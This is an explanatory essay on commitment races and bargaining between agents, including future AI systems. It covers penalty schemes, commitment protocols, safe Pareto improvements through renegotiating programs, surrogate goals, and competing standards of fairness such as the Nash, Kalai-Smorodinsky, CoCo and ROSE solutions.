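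The post also dismissed examples in which a simple, immovable agent wins, such as the rock with "$9" painted on it. Real rocks have nothing to trade. If a clever agent turned itself into a rock, the others would be dealing with the agent that chose to do so, and they could commit themselves before looking at what it had become.

Blind demands may still overlap slightly, so the post proposed a graded penalty. Suppose each player claims $5.10 out of $10 and leaves $4.90 for the other. Each destroys anything the other takes above $4.90, plus 50 cents for every dollar by which her own share falls short of $5.10. Each penalty lowers the other player's share, which raises the penalty that player imposes in return, until both have $4.70. Without the second part of the penalty, a player could claim $7 at no risk, since he would still keep $4.90 if the other player did not give in.

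The scheme works much worse when the claims are further apart. If both players claim $6 and leave $4 under the same rule, each ends up with $2, and together they destroy $6 of the $10. The post acknowledged that large overlaps would cause large losses but predicted that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well.

Its author soon had doubts, writing on 13 April 2025 that the argument assumed agents could think carefully about their commitments without accidentally imagining the other side well enough to be influenced by it. The author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, but three days later described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any opponent that made itself immovable before learning of the exception. This gets the agent something from such opponents and doesn't seem to encourage more of them, since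 they didn't know about the exception. But if agents reason like this, an agent that makes itself immovable before learning of the exception wins, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

A commenter offered a different reason for not giving in to rocks. If many rocks are former agents who turned themselves into rocks to get a better deal, other players will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, which makes the trick unprofitable. The post's author thought this might be a better explanation than the original, but became less certain that races end fairly. They still thought graded penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

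### Conditional commitments and a delay

A player could try to avoid a clash by making her commitment conditional. She might demand $6 unless she verifies that the other player has already made an incompatible commitment, in which case she withdraws her demand. This prevents a clash with someone who committed without knowing about her. But as DiGiovanni points out, each player may fear that the other will respond with a high demand on seeing that she is willing to withdraw. Both may then prefer to commit unconditionally.

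The Boomerang protocol tries to make it safer to withdraw a commitment. Parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a public blockchain or an international body, and no commitment takes effect until a fixed period has passed. It resembles a game of Chicken in which a driver who throws out the steering wheel has one chance to catch it as it flies back.

Suppose Alice registers a demand for $6, and one second later Bob registers the same demand before learning of hers. Under ordinary commitments, they would get nothing. With a one-minute delay, both have time to notice the clash. Before the minute ends, each sends the system a final decision in a coded form that nobody can read until later. Only Bob, who registered second, may make his decision depend on Alice's. He writes that he will withdraw if she keeps her demand. She keeps it, so his demand lapses and he can take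 $4.

The coding prevents a second race. If the players could reveal their final decisions early, each would hurry to show that hers was irreversible. The protocol also lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Alice would take a risk by telling Bob her decision.

A further rule lets the players improve on a hasty result. In one version of Chicken, the driver who swerves goes through a hedge and loses 20, while the other gains 10. Under this rule, the driver who registered second, and would otherwise swerve, can propose that both stop and that he publicly admit defeat and pay the winner 1. The winner then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

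Boomerang still leaves a race to register first, because whoever does so has the stronger position. A stubborn player who registers second may also refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for later games. And the system works only if people can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere. Its designer considers this the hardest condition to meet, since everyone would have to use the system simply because everyone else did.

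### Improving the outcome without settling the dispute

Another approach accepts that demands will sometimes clash and tries to make clashes less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) considered people who send representatives to play a game for them. Each person trusts her representative's skill but can't predict how the representatives will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the people could make a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the instructions that guarantees everyone does at least as well as under the original ones.

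Suppose two people send representatives to divide $10, and a clash between the representatives would start a fight that costs each person $20. The people first agree to replace the fight with a staged one that costs nothing, and tell the representatives to treat it as if it cost $20. If the representatives bargain as they would have before, every agreement stays the same and every clash costs each person $20 less. Neither person needs to know how often the representatives would clash or how they would split the money.

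The guarantee depends on the representatives playing the new game as they would have played the old one. Proofs in this area usually assume that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, and that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) state these assumptions and study improvements based on promises that others can check after the game.

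An agent can also do something similar on its own by giving its successor a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that the original agent doesn't care about, such as keeping a particular worthless object intact. If the successor gives in to threats against the object as readily as to equally credible threats against the original goal, and the object is slightly easier to threaten, anyone making a threat will target the object. If they carry out the threat, the original agent loses nothing it values.

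### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé 2025), the players submit programs that can read each other's code, as in research on program equilibrium, but they need not be in equilibrium. Each player submits the program she expects to do best given her beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong.

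Players who reason well can still clash. Suppose each expects the other to submit a program that demands $6 from most opponents but settles for $4 against one that always demands $6. Each player's best reply is then a program that always demands $6, and if both submit one, neither gets anything.

A renegotiating program has a default program inside it and proceeds as follows.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
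2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it looks for an improvement that both programs accept.
4. If they agree on one, both carry it out. Otherwise, each makes the move its default would have made.

When the two $6 demands clash, the programs might both propose $5 each, and each player then gets $5 instead of nothing. But if one program proposes $5 each and the other proposes $4 and $6, the proposals don't match and both players get nothing. The players therefore still face a bargaining problem, now over which split to propose when renegotiating. Researchers call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

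DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program accept a whole set of outcomes. The programs then choose an outcome in both sets, such that no other outcome in both sets is better for one player without being worse for the other. The table shows some possible results after both players have demanded $6. If the sets leave part of the $10 unused, the players throw that part away.

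| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $5 each | Only $5 each | $5 | $5 |
| Only $5 each | Only $4 for Player 1 and $6 for Player 2 | $0 | $0 |
| Anything that gives Player 2 at most $4 | Anything that gives Player 1 at most $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Anything that gives Player 2 at most $5 | Anything that gives Player 1 at most $4 | $4 | $5 |

In the third row, neither player has given up her claim to $6. Each would still get $6 from an opponent willing to take $4. They waste $2, as they would under Armstrong's variant of the penalty scheme, but without renegotiation they would have wasted all $10.

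### The guaranteed minimum

The main theorem in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff she could get in any outcome on the Pareto boundary.

The guarantee's value depends on the game. If the players can divide the $10 in any way, the boundary includes a split of $10 and $0, so the guarantee is zero. Suppose instead that a law requires any division to give each player at least $4, though they may throw money away afterwards. The boundary then runs from a $6/$4 split to a $4/$6 split, and the guarantee is $4 each. The theorem is most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. If a clash in the unrestricted game led to a fight that cost each player $20, the guarantee would save both players that loss.

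Player 1 can accept the guaranteed minimum without weakening her position. Suppose the law applies and she would otherwise get nothing against a certain program. She adds to her set the outcomes in which Player 2 gets exactly $4 and she gets between $4 and $6. Player 2 could have had $4 by giving in to her original demand, so the addition gives him no reason to hold out. If he reasons the same way, both sets contain the outcome in which each player gets $4.

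She would take a risk by also adding $5 each, because Player 2 would then have a reason to reject $6 and $4 and wait for something better. Her additions also have to depend on the other program. If she accepted $4 each from every program, the programs might settle on it when she would otherwise have got more.

The theorem needs several assumptions.

- The players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can check whether the other program has the right form.
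- A program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default, so nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate.
- If a player adds the minimum to her set, the only change others make in response is to add similar outcomes to theirs.
- A player who expects to do equally well with a larger set or a smaller one chooses the larger.

The programs also need a common rule for choosing among suitable outcomes when their sets share more than one. If the sets gain outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the rule's original choice, its new choice must not leave anyone worse off.

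According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, the players don't need to bargain over this rule, because they have no reason to expect better results from one rule than from another. Suppose both sets contain a division that gives Player 1 $5.50 and Player 2 $4.50, and also the reverse. One rule picks the first division and another picks the second. But the players can reach the same results under either rule, because they can narrow their sets to the single division they would have reached under the other. One player can therefore name a rule and the other can accept it, as long as both use the same one. Their only conflict of interest is over which sets to choose.

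More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a higher minimum. Suppose each player believes the other will almost certainly give way in the last round, so each offers only a few cents more in every round while waiting. Every round makes both better off, yet they can finish with barely more than $4 each.

### When a safety net raises the demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off for any given pair of demands, but it doesn't guarantee a better result if the players demand more because they expect to renegotiate.

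In the earlier example, a player chose between committing to $6 and waiting, and the risk of a clash often made waiting better. Now suppose that both players know a clash will lead to $4 each. Committing earns 6(1 − *q*) + 4*q* dollars on average, while waiting still earns 5(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Committing is better unless the other player is certain to commit, in which case the two options are equal. Renegotiation therefore removes the reason to wait, and if both players commit, each gets $4, less than the $4.80 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing.

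DiGiovanni compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and describes two conditions that might prevent it. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

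An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. It might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the other side to take part, and it would have demanded 50 per cent had it known otherwise. In the model where players submit programs independently, renegotiation automatically satisfies participation independence, since no player can adjust her program to the other's choice. The players who commit to $6 in the example also satisfy it, and still end up with less. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary.

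The agenda lists other gaps in the case for renegotiation. The published theorem covers players who commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument also holds when one side can move first and influence the other, but DiGiovanni says this needs checking. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may fail if agents judge each other by crude signs, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against programs that do.

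The published algorithm also has a flaw. It offers the guaranteed minimum to any program that renegotiates in the required form, even one that has raised its demands against programs like itself, so an opponent loses little by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. The condition would require each program to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which may be much harder outside the model.

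Later work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list adds that an agent may opt out of an improvement to look aggressive. Agents could also lose the option by accident. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to avoid a worse conflict.

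### Cheaper disagreement, not fairer division

These methods reduce what the parties lose when they disagree, but they don't make the result fair. The agenda presents two features as advantages, that the parties can benefit without agreeing on what is fair and that each can keep its original demands and bargaining power. If one player demands $9 and the other expects this and asks for $1, the demands are compatible and nothing is wasted, so the programs have nothing to renegotiate and the players keep the 9 to 1 split.

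The same is true when the improvement replaces a violent conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory, but instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both avoid the fighting, but a party with a 90% chance of winning the war has a 90% chance of winning the lottery, whoever has the better claim to the land.

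## Where a standard of fairness could come from

A lottery that copies the odds of a war favours the stronger army. Anyone who objects to the result needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on military strength. A responder who refuses unfair offers with a calibrated probability also needs a standard of fairness. Theorists have proposed several sources for such a standard. Each gives a definite answer in at least some games, but it is often unclear how much of the answer follows from rational self-interest and how much the theorist has added.

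### Three ways to divide a pie

A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities that two parties could reach together and their disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from every such problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, defines three of them:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.
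- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. A party's largest possible gain is the most she could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.
- The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, which usually means equal gains.

Garrido-Merchán applies all three to dividing a pie. Player 1's utility is her share, *x*. Player 2's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − *x*), so he dislikes risk and would rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

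The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' utilities, *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives Player 1 two thirds of the pie. Each player would get a utility of 1 from the whole pie, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives Player 1 a share of 0.618. The egalitarian solution also equalises the players' utilities, so it gives her the same share.

Doubling every number on Player 2's utility scale changes none of his choices. The Nash product doubles for every division, so it is still largest when Player 1's share is 2/3. Player 2's largest possible gain doubles along with his actual gain, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky share stays at 0.618. (The definition above implies this, although Garrido-Merchán describes the solution as dependent on scale.) The egalitarian solution now requires *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), so Player 1's share rises to 0.828. Of the three solutions, only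 the egalitarian one depends on the units, because it alone requires comparing the two players' utilities.

Gauthier's standard, minimax relative concession, is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when there are two players. A player's relative concession is the fraction of her largest possible gain that she gives up. The larger of the two concessions is smallest when they are equal, and players who give up equal fractions also keep equal fractions, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires. In the pie example, each gives up 38.2 per cent.

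Gauthier thought rational bargainers would settle there, because nobody can expect another person to concede more than she would concede herself. But Player 1 does better under the Nash solution, and a purely self-interested bargainer has no evident reason to measure concessions as fractions of the most she could have gained. The idea that equal fractions are equal sacrifices is itself a standard of fairness.

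### What the axioms assume

Nash supported his solution with four axioms:

- No other available outcome is better for both parties.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Changing the scale of a party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Roughly, if the options improve for one party while the other's largest possible gain stays the same, the first party must not end up with less.

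Both axioms sound reasonable, but each has awkward consequences without the other. Suppose a law forbids Player 1 from taking more than 2/3 of the pie. The Nash solution still gives her 2/3, which the law allows. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, her largest possible gain falls to 2/3 and her share falls from 0.618 to 0.48, even though the law only bans shares larger than the one she was getting.

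The Nash solution can leave a player worse off when that player's options improve. Suppose two players can reach utilities of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or any lottery between them. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. Now they discover a way to reach (100, 70). Whatever utility Player 1 gets, Player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so Player 2 loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives each player about 77.

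Rational self-interest doesn't determine which of these results the players should accept. It gives them some reason to avoid waste, and the way game theorists measure utility supports the axiom about scale. The symmetry axiom is harder to derive. It requires equal treatment when the description of the problem doesn't distinguish the parties, even if one is more patient or better at making commitments.

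The axioms also don't determine the disagreement point. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) distinguishes what a party gets while there is no agreement from what she could get by leaving. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and Player 1 has an alternative worth $4. If she receives the $4 while talks are deadlocked, the Nash solution gives her $7, her $4 plus half of the remaining $6.

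Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one of them can get $4 elsewhere, but only by walking out. The other has no alternative. The economists Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argue that she should get $5, because nobody would believe a threat to leave a $5 deal for $4. If her alternative were worth $6, she could credibly threaten to leave, so her share would rise to $6. Treating the $6 as her disagreement payoff would instead give her $8, which is the $6 plus half of what remains.

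A defender of Nash could say that his solution supplies the common scale that "equal gains" lacked, but that scale doesn't measure who benefits more. Suppose each unit of Player 2's utility in the pie problem counts as 1.155 units of Player 1's. When Player 1 gets two thirds of the pie, both players then gain 0.667 and their total is as large as it can be. No other division has both properties, whatever units one chooses. But the 1.155 depends on the options available to the players, and it would change if they had different options, even if neither became needier.

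### Patient bargainers

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers leads to the Nash solution without using Nash's axioms. Suppose each round of delay multiplies both players' utilities by *δ*, a number slightly below 1. Let *x* be Player 1's share when she makes the offer, and *y* her share when Player 2 makes it. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

*y* = *δx* and √(1 − *x*) = *δ*√(1 − *y*).

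The product of the two players' utilities is the same for both offers: *x*√(1 − *x*) = *y*√(1 − *y*). The offers therefore lie on opposite sides of the division that maximizes this product. As *δ* approaches 1 and delay matters less, they converge on that division, which is the Nash solution. If Player 1 makes the first offer, she gets 0.701 of the pie when *δ* is 0.9 and 0.670 when it is 0.99.

Here the Nash solution does follow from self-interest, given equal patience and no way to commit. But the model gives Player 2 only a third of the pie because small amounts matter so much to him when he has little. A hungry person could have the same utility function. The model explains why hunger weakens his bargaining position, but many people would think his hunger entitles him to a larger share.

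### Contributions and the power to harm

The Shapley value gives each person the average of what they add to the group's total over every order of arrival. Suppose two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and a matching pair sells for $6. A left-glove owner adds $6 only if she arrives after the right-glove owner and before the other left-glove owner, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The Shapley value therefore gives each left-glove owner $1 and the right-glove owner $4.

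Garrido-Merchán compares this with the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. The only such division here gives all $6 to the owner of the right glove, since she could otherwise get a lower price from whichever left-glove owner received less. Unlike the Shapley value, which is based on average contributions, the core reflects how easily one person can replace another.

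Contribution and bargaining power are related ideas. *Bargaining and value* derives both the Shapley value and the Nash solution from a single model of bargaining. The model yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable, as money is between people who value it equally, and the Nash solution when the only possible outcomes are unanimous agreement and no agreement.

Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what each group could achieve without the others. This is easy in the glove example but harder when the people left out could harm the group, because someone must then decide whether to count that harm.

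The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is one possible standard of fairness. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a game in which the players share every payoff equally and a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An outcome that pays the players *a* and *b* in the original game pays each of them (*a* + *b*)/2 in the shared game. In the contest, it pays the first player (*a* − *b*)/2 and the second (*b* − *a*)/2. Each player's CoCo value is the highest payoff available to her in the shared game plus what she gets when both play the contest optimally.

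*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a short account of the theory, gives an example in which one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The largest total is 680, so each player gets 340 from the shared game. In the contest, the row player can guarantee herself 100 by choosing the bottom row. The CoCo value is therefore 440 for her and 240 for the column player. To achieve it, they choose bottom and left, and she pays him 160.

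The contest rewards players for the threats they can make. Suppose Alice and Bob can share a surplus of $10, but if they fail to agree, Alice can harm Bob by $4 at no cost to herself. The shared game gives them $5 each. The contest then moves $2, half of the $4 difference, from Bob to Alice, so she ends up with $7 and he ends up with $3. Every further dollar of harm she could do earns her another 50 cents. If she could harm him by $20, she would get $15, and he would be $5 worse off than if they had never met.

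Several theories lead to this result. According to Kalai and Kalai, the solutions that Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten proposed for games with threats all coincide when two players can make side payments. *Cooperative Strategic Games* sets out axioms for a value in games with any number of players. Under the first axiom, everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat, meaning that no group could secure a larger total than the remaining players in an all-out contest.

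Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value gives everyone an incentive to invent worse ways of hurting others. Under the CoCo value, a device that someone would pay $1,000 to avoid is worth $500 to its owner, even if she never uses it. Appel traces the problem to the axiom that a player should never lose by gaining an option. In Chicken, a driver whose car has never had a steering wheel goes straight, and a sensible opponent swerves. If she gains the ability to steer, her opponent can reasonably expect her to swerve some of the time, so the new option can leave her worse off. Yielding to harm that nobody could have prevented doesn't give people a reason to reward harm that someone chose to threaten.

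Diffractor suggests starting instead from what the parties would do if talks failed and each pursued only her own interests. But many games have several such outcomes, so the parties would still have to choose one. A commenter raised a deeper objection: an updateless agent may adopt any policy that benefits her, including going straight in Chicken if bargaining fails. She may make this threat even if she would not want to carry it out afterwards, because she evaluates the policy as a whole rather than the act alone.

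### The ROSE value

Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is easiest to follow when one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob runs a workshop beside Alice's house. Ordinary work earns him $6 and has no effect on her. Quiet work would earn him $2 and be worth $8 to her. Running his loudest machine would earn him $5 and cost her $10.

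Quiet work produces the largest total, $10. Under the CoCo value, Bob's threat is to run the loud machine, because that puts him $15 ahead of Alice. He ends up with $12.50 and she loses $2.50. Under the ROSE value, Bob gets the $6 he could earn by doing what is best for himself, and Alice gets the other $4. She pays him $4 to work quietly, plus perhaps a cent so that he prefers it.

Diffractor proved that this is the only division for games of this kind that meets five conditions. The parties waste nothing, and each gets at least what they could guarantee alone. Duplicate options make no difference, and Bob never loses by gaining an option. The result also stays the same if Bob gains a free way of destroying utility. In the workshop example, the proof has four steps.

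1. Give Bob only two options: quiet work, and a button that gives him $6 and Alice $4. He can guarantee himself $6, she gets at least $4 whatever he does, and the total is at most $10. They must therefore get exactly $6 and $4.
2. Let Bob also destroy as much of either person's money as he likes. By the condition on threats, the result stays the same.
3. Add ordinary work and the loud machine. Bob could produce either result by pressing the button and destroying some money, so these options are duplicates and again change nothing.
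4. Remove the button and the power to destroy money. Bob can't gain by losing options, so he gets at most $6, and ordinary work still guarantees him that much. Alice gets the remaining $4.

When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages two cases. In each, one party commits to a move and gives the other just enough to cooperate, and the other then takes any further gain from their best joint plan. With more players, it averages over every order in which they could move. Diffractor proved that adding free buttons that destroy other players' utility never changes the value, provided that players can press them alongside any other move, so Alice's power to harm Bob would earn her nothing in the $10 division.

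The ROSE value doesn't stop threats that depend on what the victim does. Suppose Alice can sabotage Bob's machines at no cost to herself, so that he earns nothing from ordinary or loud work but still earns $2 from quiet work. If she moves first, his best option is to work quietly, and she gets $8. If he moves first, she gets $4 as before. Her ROSE value therefore rises from $4 to $6. More destructive sabotage would not earn her any more, so she has less incentive to escalate than under the CoCo value. This is why Diffractor calls the property threat resistance rather than immunity.

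Diffractor also extended the idea to bargaining without money. At a ROSE point, both players fall equally short of the best they could have had, if one converts their utilities at the rate at which the available outcomes trade one for the other. In the pie problem, one unit of Player 2's utility costs Player 1 2√(1 − *x*) units. The condition is therefore

1 − *x* = 2√(1 − *x*) × (1 − √(1 − *x*)),

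which gives Player 1 a share of 5/9, or 0.556. The table compares her share under each solution. In the last column, failing to agree would hurt Player 2 as much as receiving the whole pie would benefit him.

| Solution | Original problem | Player 2's utility scale doubled | Failure hurts Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
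| ROSE | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The egalitarian solution gives Player 1 everything in the last case, because Player 2 already gains a full unit by avoiding the harm. The ROSE share doesn't change, because the most either player could ask for is still the whole pie.

This resistance can produce strange prices. A commenter described a baker who has made a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. He has no use for it, so under the ROSE value she pays him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him $1. The commenter suggested that he phone Alice before baking. If she was certain to want the loaf, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there was only an even chance that she would want it, she would commit to paying $2.02 if she did. But once he has baked the loaf, she would rather pay a cent, so he needs customers who keep these agreements.

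The price also depends on how the sale is described, and someone must decide which description fits. For example, if nothing happens unless the baker and Alice settle on the same price, the ROSE value splits the gain equally. Diffractor also had no argument that the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. An agent that wants to discourage threats has a reason to care about threat resistance, but this reason doesn't establish the other conditions.

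### What a decision theory would do against itself

One might hope to avoid choosing conditions by finding the right decision theory, running it once as each player in the bargaining, and using the resulting division of the pie.

Slepnev doubted that any program could do this in every game, because it would then define fairness for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for both copies than mutual defection, but in the pie problem the copies have conflicting interests and different utility functions. The program would have to produce one particular share for Player 1 while trying only to maximise its own payoff in each role.

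Slepnev had tried to find a fair point himself, using only the shape of the Pareto boundary. His rule rescales each player's utility so that it varies by one unit along the boundary, then maximises the sum. In the pie problem, Player 1 gets three quarters. But when two people divide $10 and care equally about each dollar, every split has the same sum, so the rule doesn't choose one. Wei Dai also pointed out that a player could be given a wasteful extra option that guaranteed her more than her supposedly fair payoff without changing the boundary, and she would then take that option. Slepnev later abandoned the approach.

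Another contributor suggested treating the two players as a single agent whose utility is the sum of the logarithms of their gains. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the gains, so the agent would choose the Nash solution. But the contributor had to choose the agent's utility function, and an agent that maximised the smaller gain instead would choose the egalitarian solution.

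More than one program might play well against itself. Suppose one program always reaches the Nash solution with a copy of itself, and another always reaches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with a copy of itself. If the first represents Player 1 and the second represents Player 2, they claim 66.7 and 38.2 per cent of the pie, which add up to more than the whole.

### Focal points

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) offers a different way to choose among stable outcomes. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. It is no better a meeting place than many others, but it stands out, and people expect others to notice that it does. Such an outcome is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

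An even split of $10 stands out in a similar way. Once people expect it, nobody gains by misjudging what others think is fair, as under Yudkowsky's rule. If both players in the pie problem expect the Nash solution, a player who follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by mistake either causes a clash or leaves about 5 per cent of the pie unclaimed.

The same incentive supports unequal standards. In a district where landlords have always taken two thirds of the harvest, that share may be the focal point. A tenant who claims half will lose his lease even if half would be fair.

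More than one division may stand out in the same bargain, such as equal shares before tax and equal shares after it. The ROSE value has the same difficulty, because some bargaining problems have several ROSE points. Diffractor tentatively suggests treating the choice between them as a new bargaining problem and applying the ROSE value again. Each round should leave less to argue about, but both parties must already agree to settle the dispute this way.

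### Parties who never interact

Focal points matter most when the parties can't talk at all. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents so far apart in the universe that none can affect another. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. An agent who accepts evidential decision theory (EDT) can treat her choice as evidence about theirs, so if she gives some weight to their goals, she should expect them to give some to hers.

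This leaves open how much weight each goal should receive. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend them locally on either goal, and both care about what happens in both places. Alice's utility rises by one for each unit anyone spends on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and spending *r* units on it in one place gives him a utility of √(2*r*). If both pursue only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

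Both would benefit if each spent a little on Bob's goal, where the first units achieve the most, and the rest on Alice's. Treutlein proves that they can reach the Pareto boundary only if both maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. The simplest choice is to weight the two utilities equally. Each would then spend half a unit on Bob's goal, giving Alice 14 and Bob 2, so Bob would do better by refusing to take part.

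Rescaling the utilities first, for example by how much they vary, doesn't reliably prevent this. Treutlein therefore prefers a bargaining solution. Under the Nash solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84.

Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a focal point because distant agents might independently find its axioms plausible. The agents must also agree on a disagreement point, which is normally the outcome if talks fail, but here there are no talks. They could use the outcome if everyone pursued only their own goals, or the outcome if everyone chose the fallback that most improved their bargaining position. Treutlein thinks that coercion shouldn't matter when nobody makes explicit threats, but does not rule out that it might, and shows that a disagreement point based on threats can leave an agent worse off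 than in a Nash equilibrium.

With more than two agents, some may do better by cooperating only among themselves. Even if all the agents accepted the Nash solution, they would still need to agree on who belonged to the group.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Harsanyi and Rawls both looked for fairness in the choice people would make without knowing who they would be. Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes and circumstances, so a rational chooser maximises average utility. In the pie problem, the chooser maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*), which gives Player 1 three quarters of the pie.

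Rawls argued that the chooser should protect the worst-off position, though he measured positions by goods such as liberties and income, not by utility. Applied to the utilities in the pie problem, his principle gives the egalitarian share of 0.618.

Both answers depend on comparing different people's utilities. If we double the scale on which we measure Player 2's utility, Harsanyi's chooser gives him the whole pie, while protecting the worst-off player raises Player 1's share to 0.828.

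Harsanyi also proved a theorem, summarised in Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, that a collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it is to favour any option that everyone favours. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, so the theorem narrows down the form of the standard, but someone must still decide how much each person counts.

Binmore tried to explain where the weights come from. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, Ślepowroński describes Binmore's idea of empathetic preferences, such as preferring to be Eve wearing a fig leaf rather than Adam eating an apple. A person with a consistent set of these preferences has a rate at which she trades Adam's utility for Eve's. Binmore thinks that people from similar backgrounds come to use similar rates through social evolution. He calls the resulting weights social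 indices.

His Meeting Game shows how much depends on these weights. Adam and Eve must choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows three of the places.

| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Solution that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Egalitarian |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Nash |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | Utilitarian (largest total) |

At location 6, Adam and Eve each gain 24 compared with failing to meet. If each unit of Eve's gain counts as 1.5 units of Adam's, the weighted gains are equal at location 7, and Eve's payoff falls from 26 to 22. Under the utilitarian rule, however, a larger weight helps her. If her gains count double, the rule selects location 3, where she gets 34 and Adam gets 16.

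Binmore thinks people use the veil of ignorance to choose among the many arrangements that repeated dealings can sustain, though he doesn't claim that rationality or morality obliges them to. They know who they are, but settle on what they would have agreed to if they hadn't known. As Ślepowroński points out, the weights also reflect people's relative power, so Binmore's version allows much more inequality than Rawls's.

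### Whether an updateless agent is behind the veil

An updateless agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet observed its situation, which seems similar to choosing behind a veil of ignorance. If a coin toss decides who will be the proposer in a $10 ultimatum game, any shared custom for splitting the money gives each player $5 on average, but a player who dislikes risk can still prefer one custom to another. If her utility is the square root of her money, an even split gives her a utility of 2.24 for certain, while a split of $9 and $1 gives her 2 on average. She therefore has a selfish reason to prefer the even split, and if she is updateless, she keeps to it after the toss.

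But she considers only how she would fare in each role, while Harsanyi's chooser also imagines having the other person's tastes. If a coin decided who received which share of the pie, Player 1 would judge both shares by her own utility function. Every division would give her half the pie on average, so she would have no preference. Player 2 dislikes risk and would want equal shares. Neither would prefer the division Harsanyi's method recommends, which gives Player 1 three quarters, or need to compare utilities between people.

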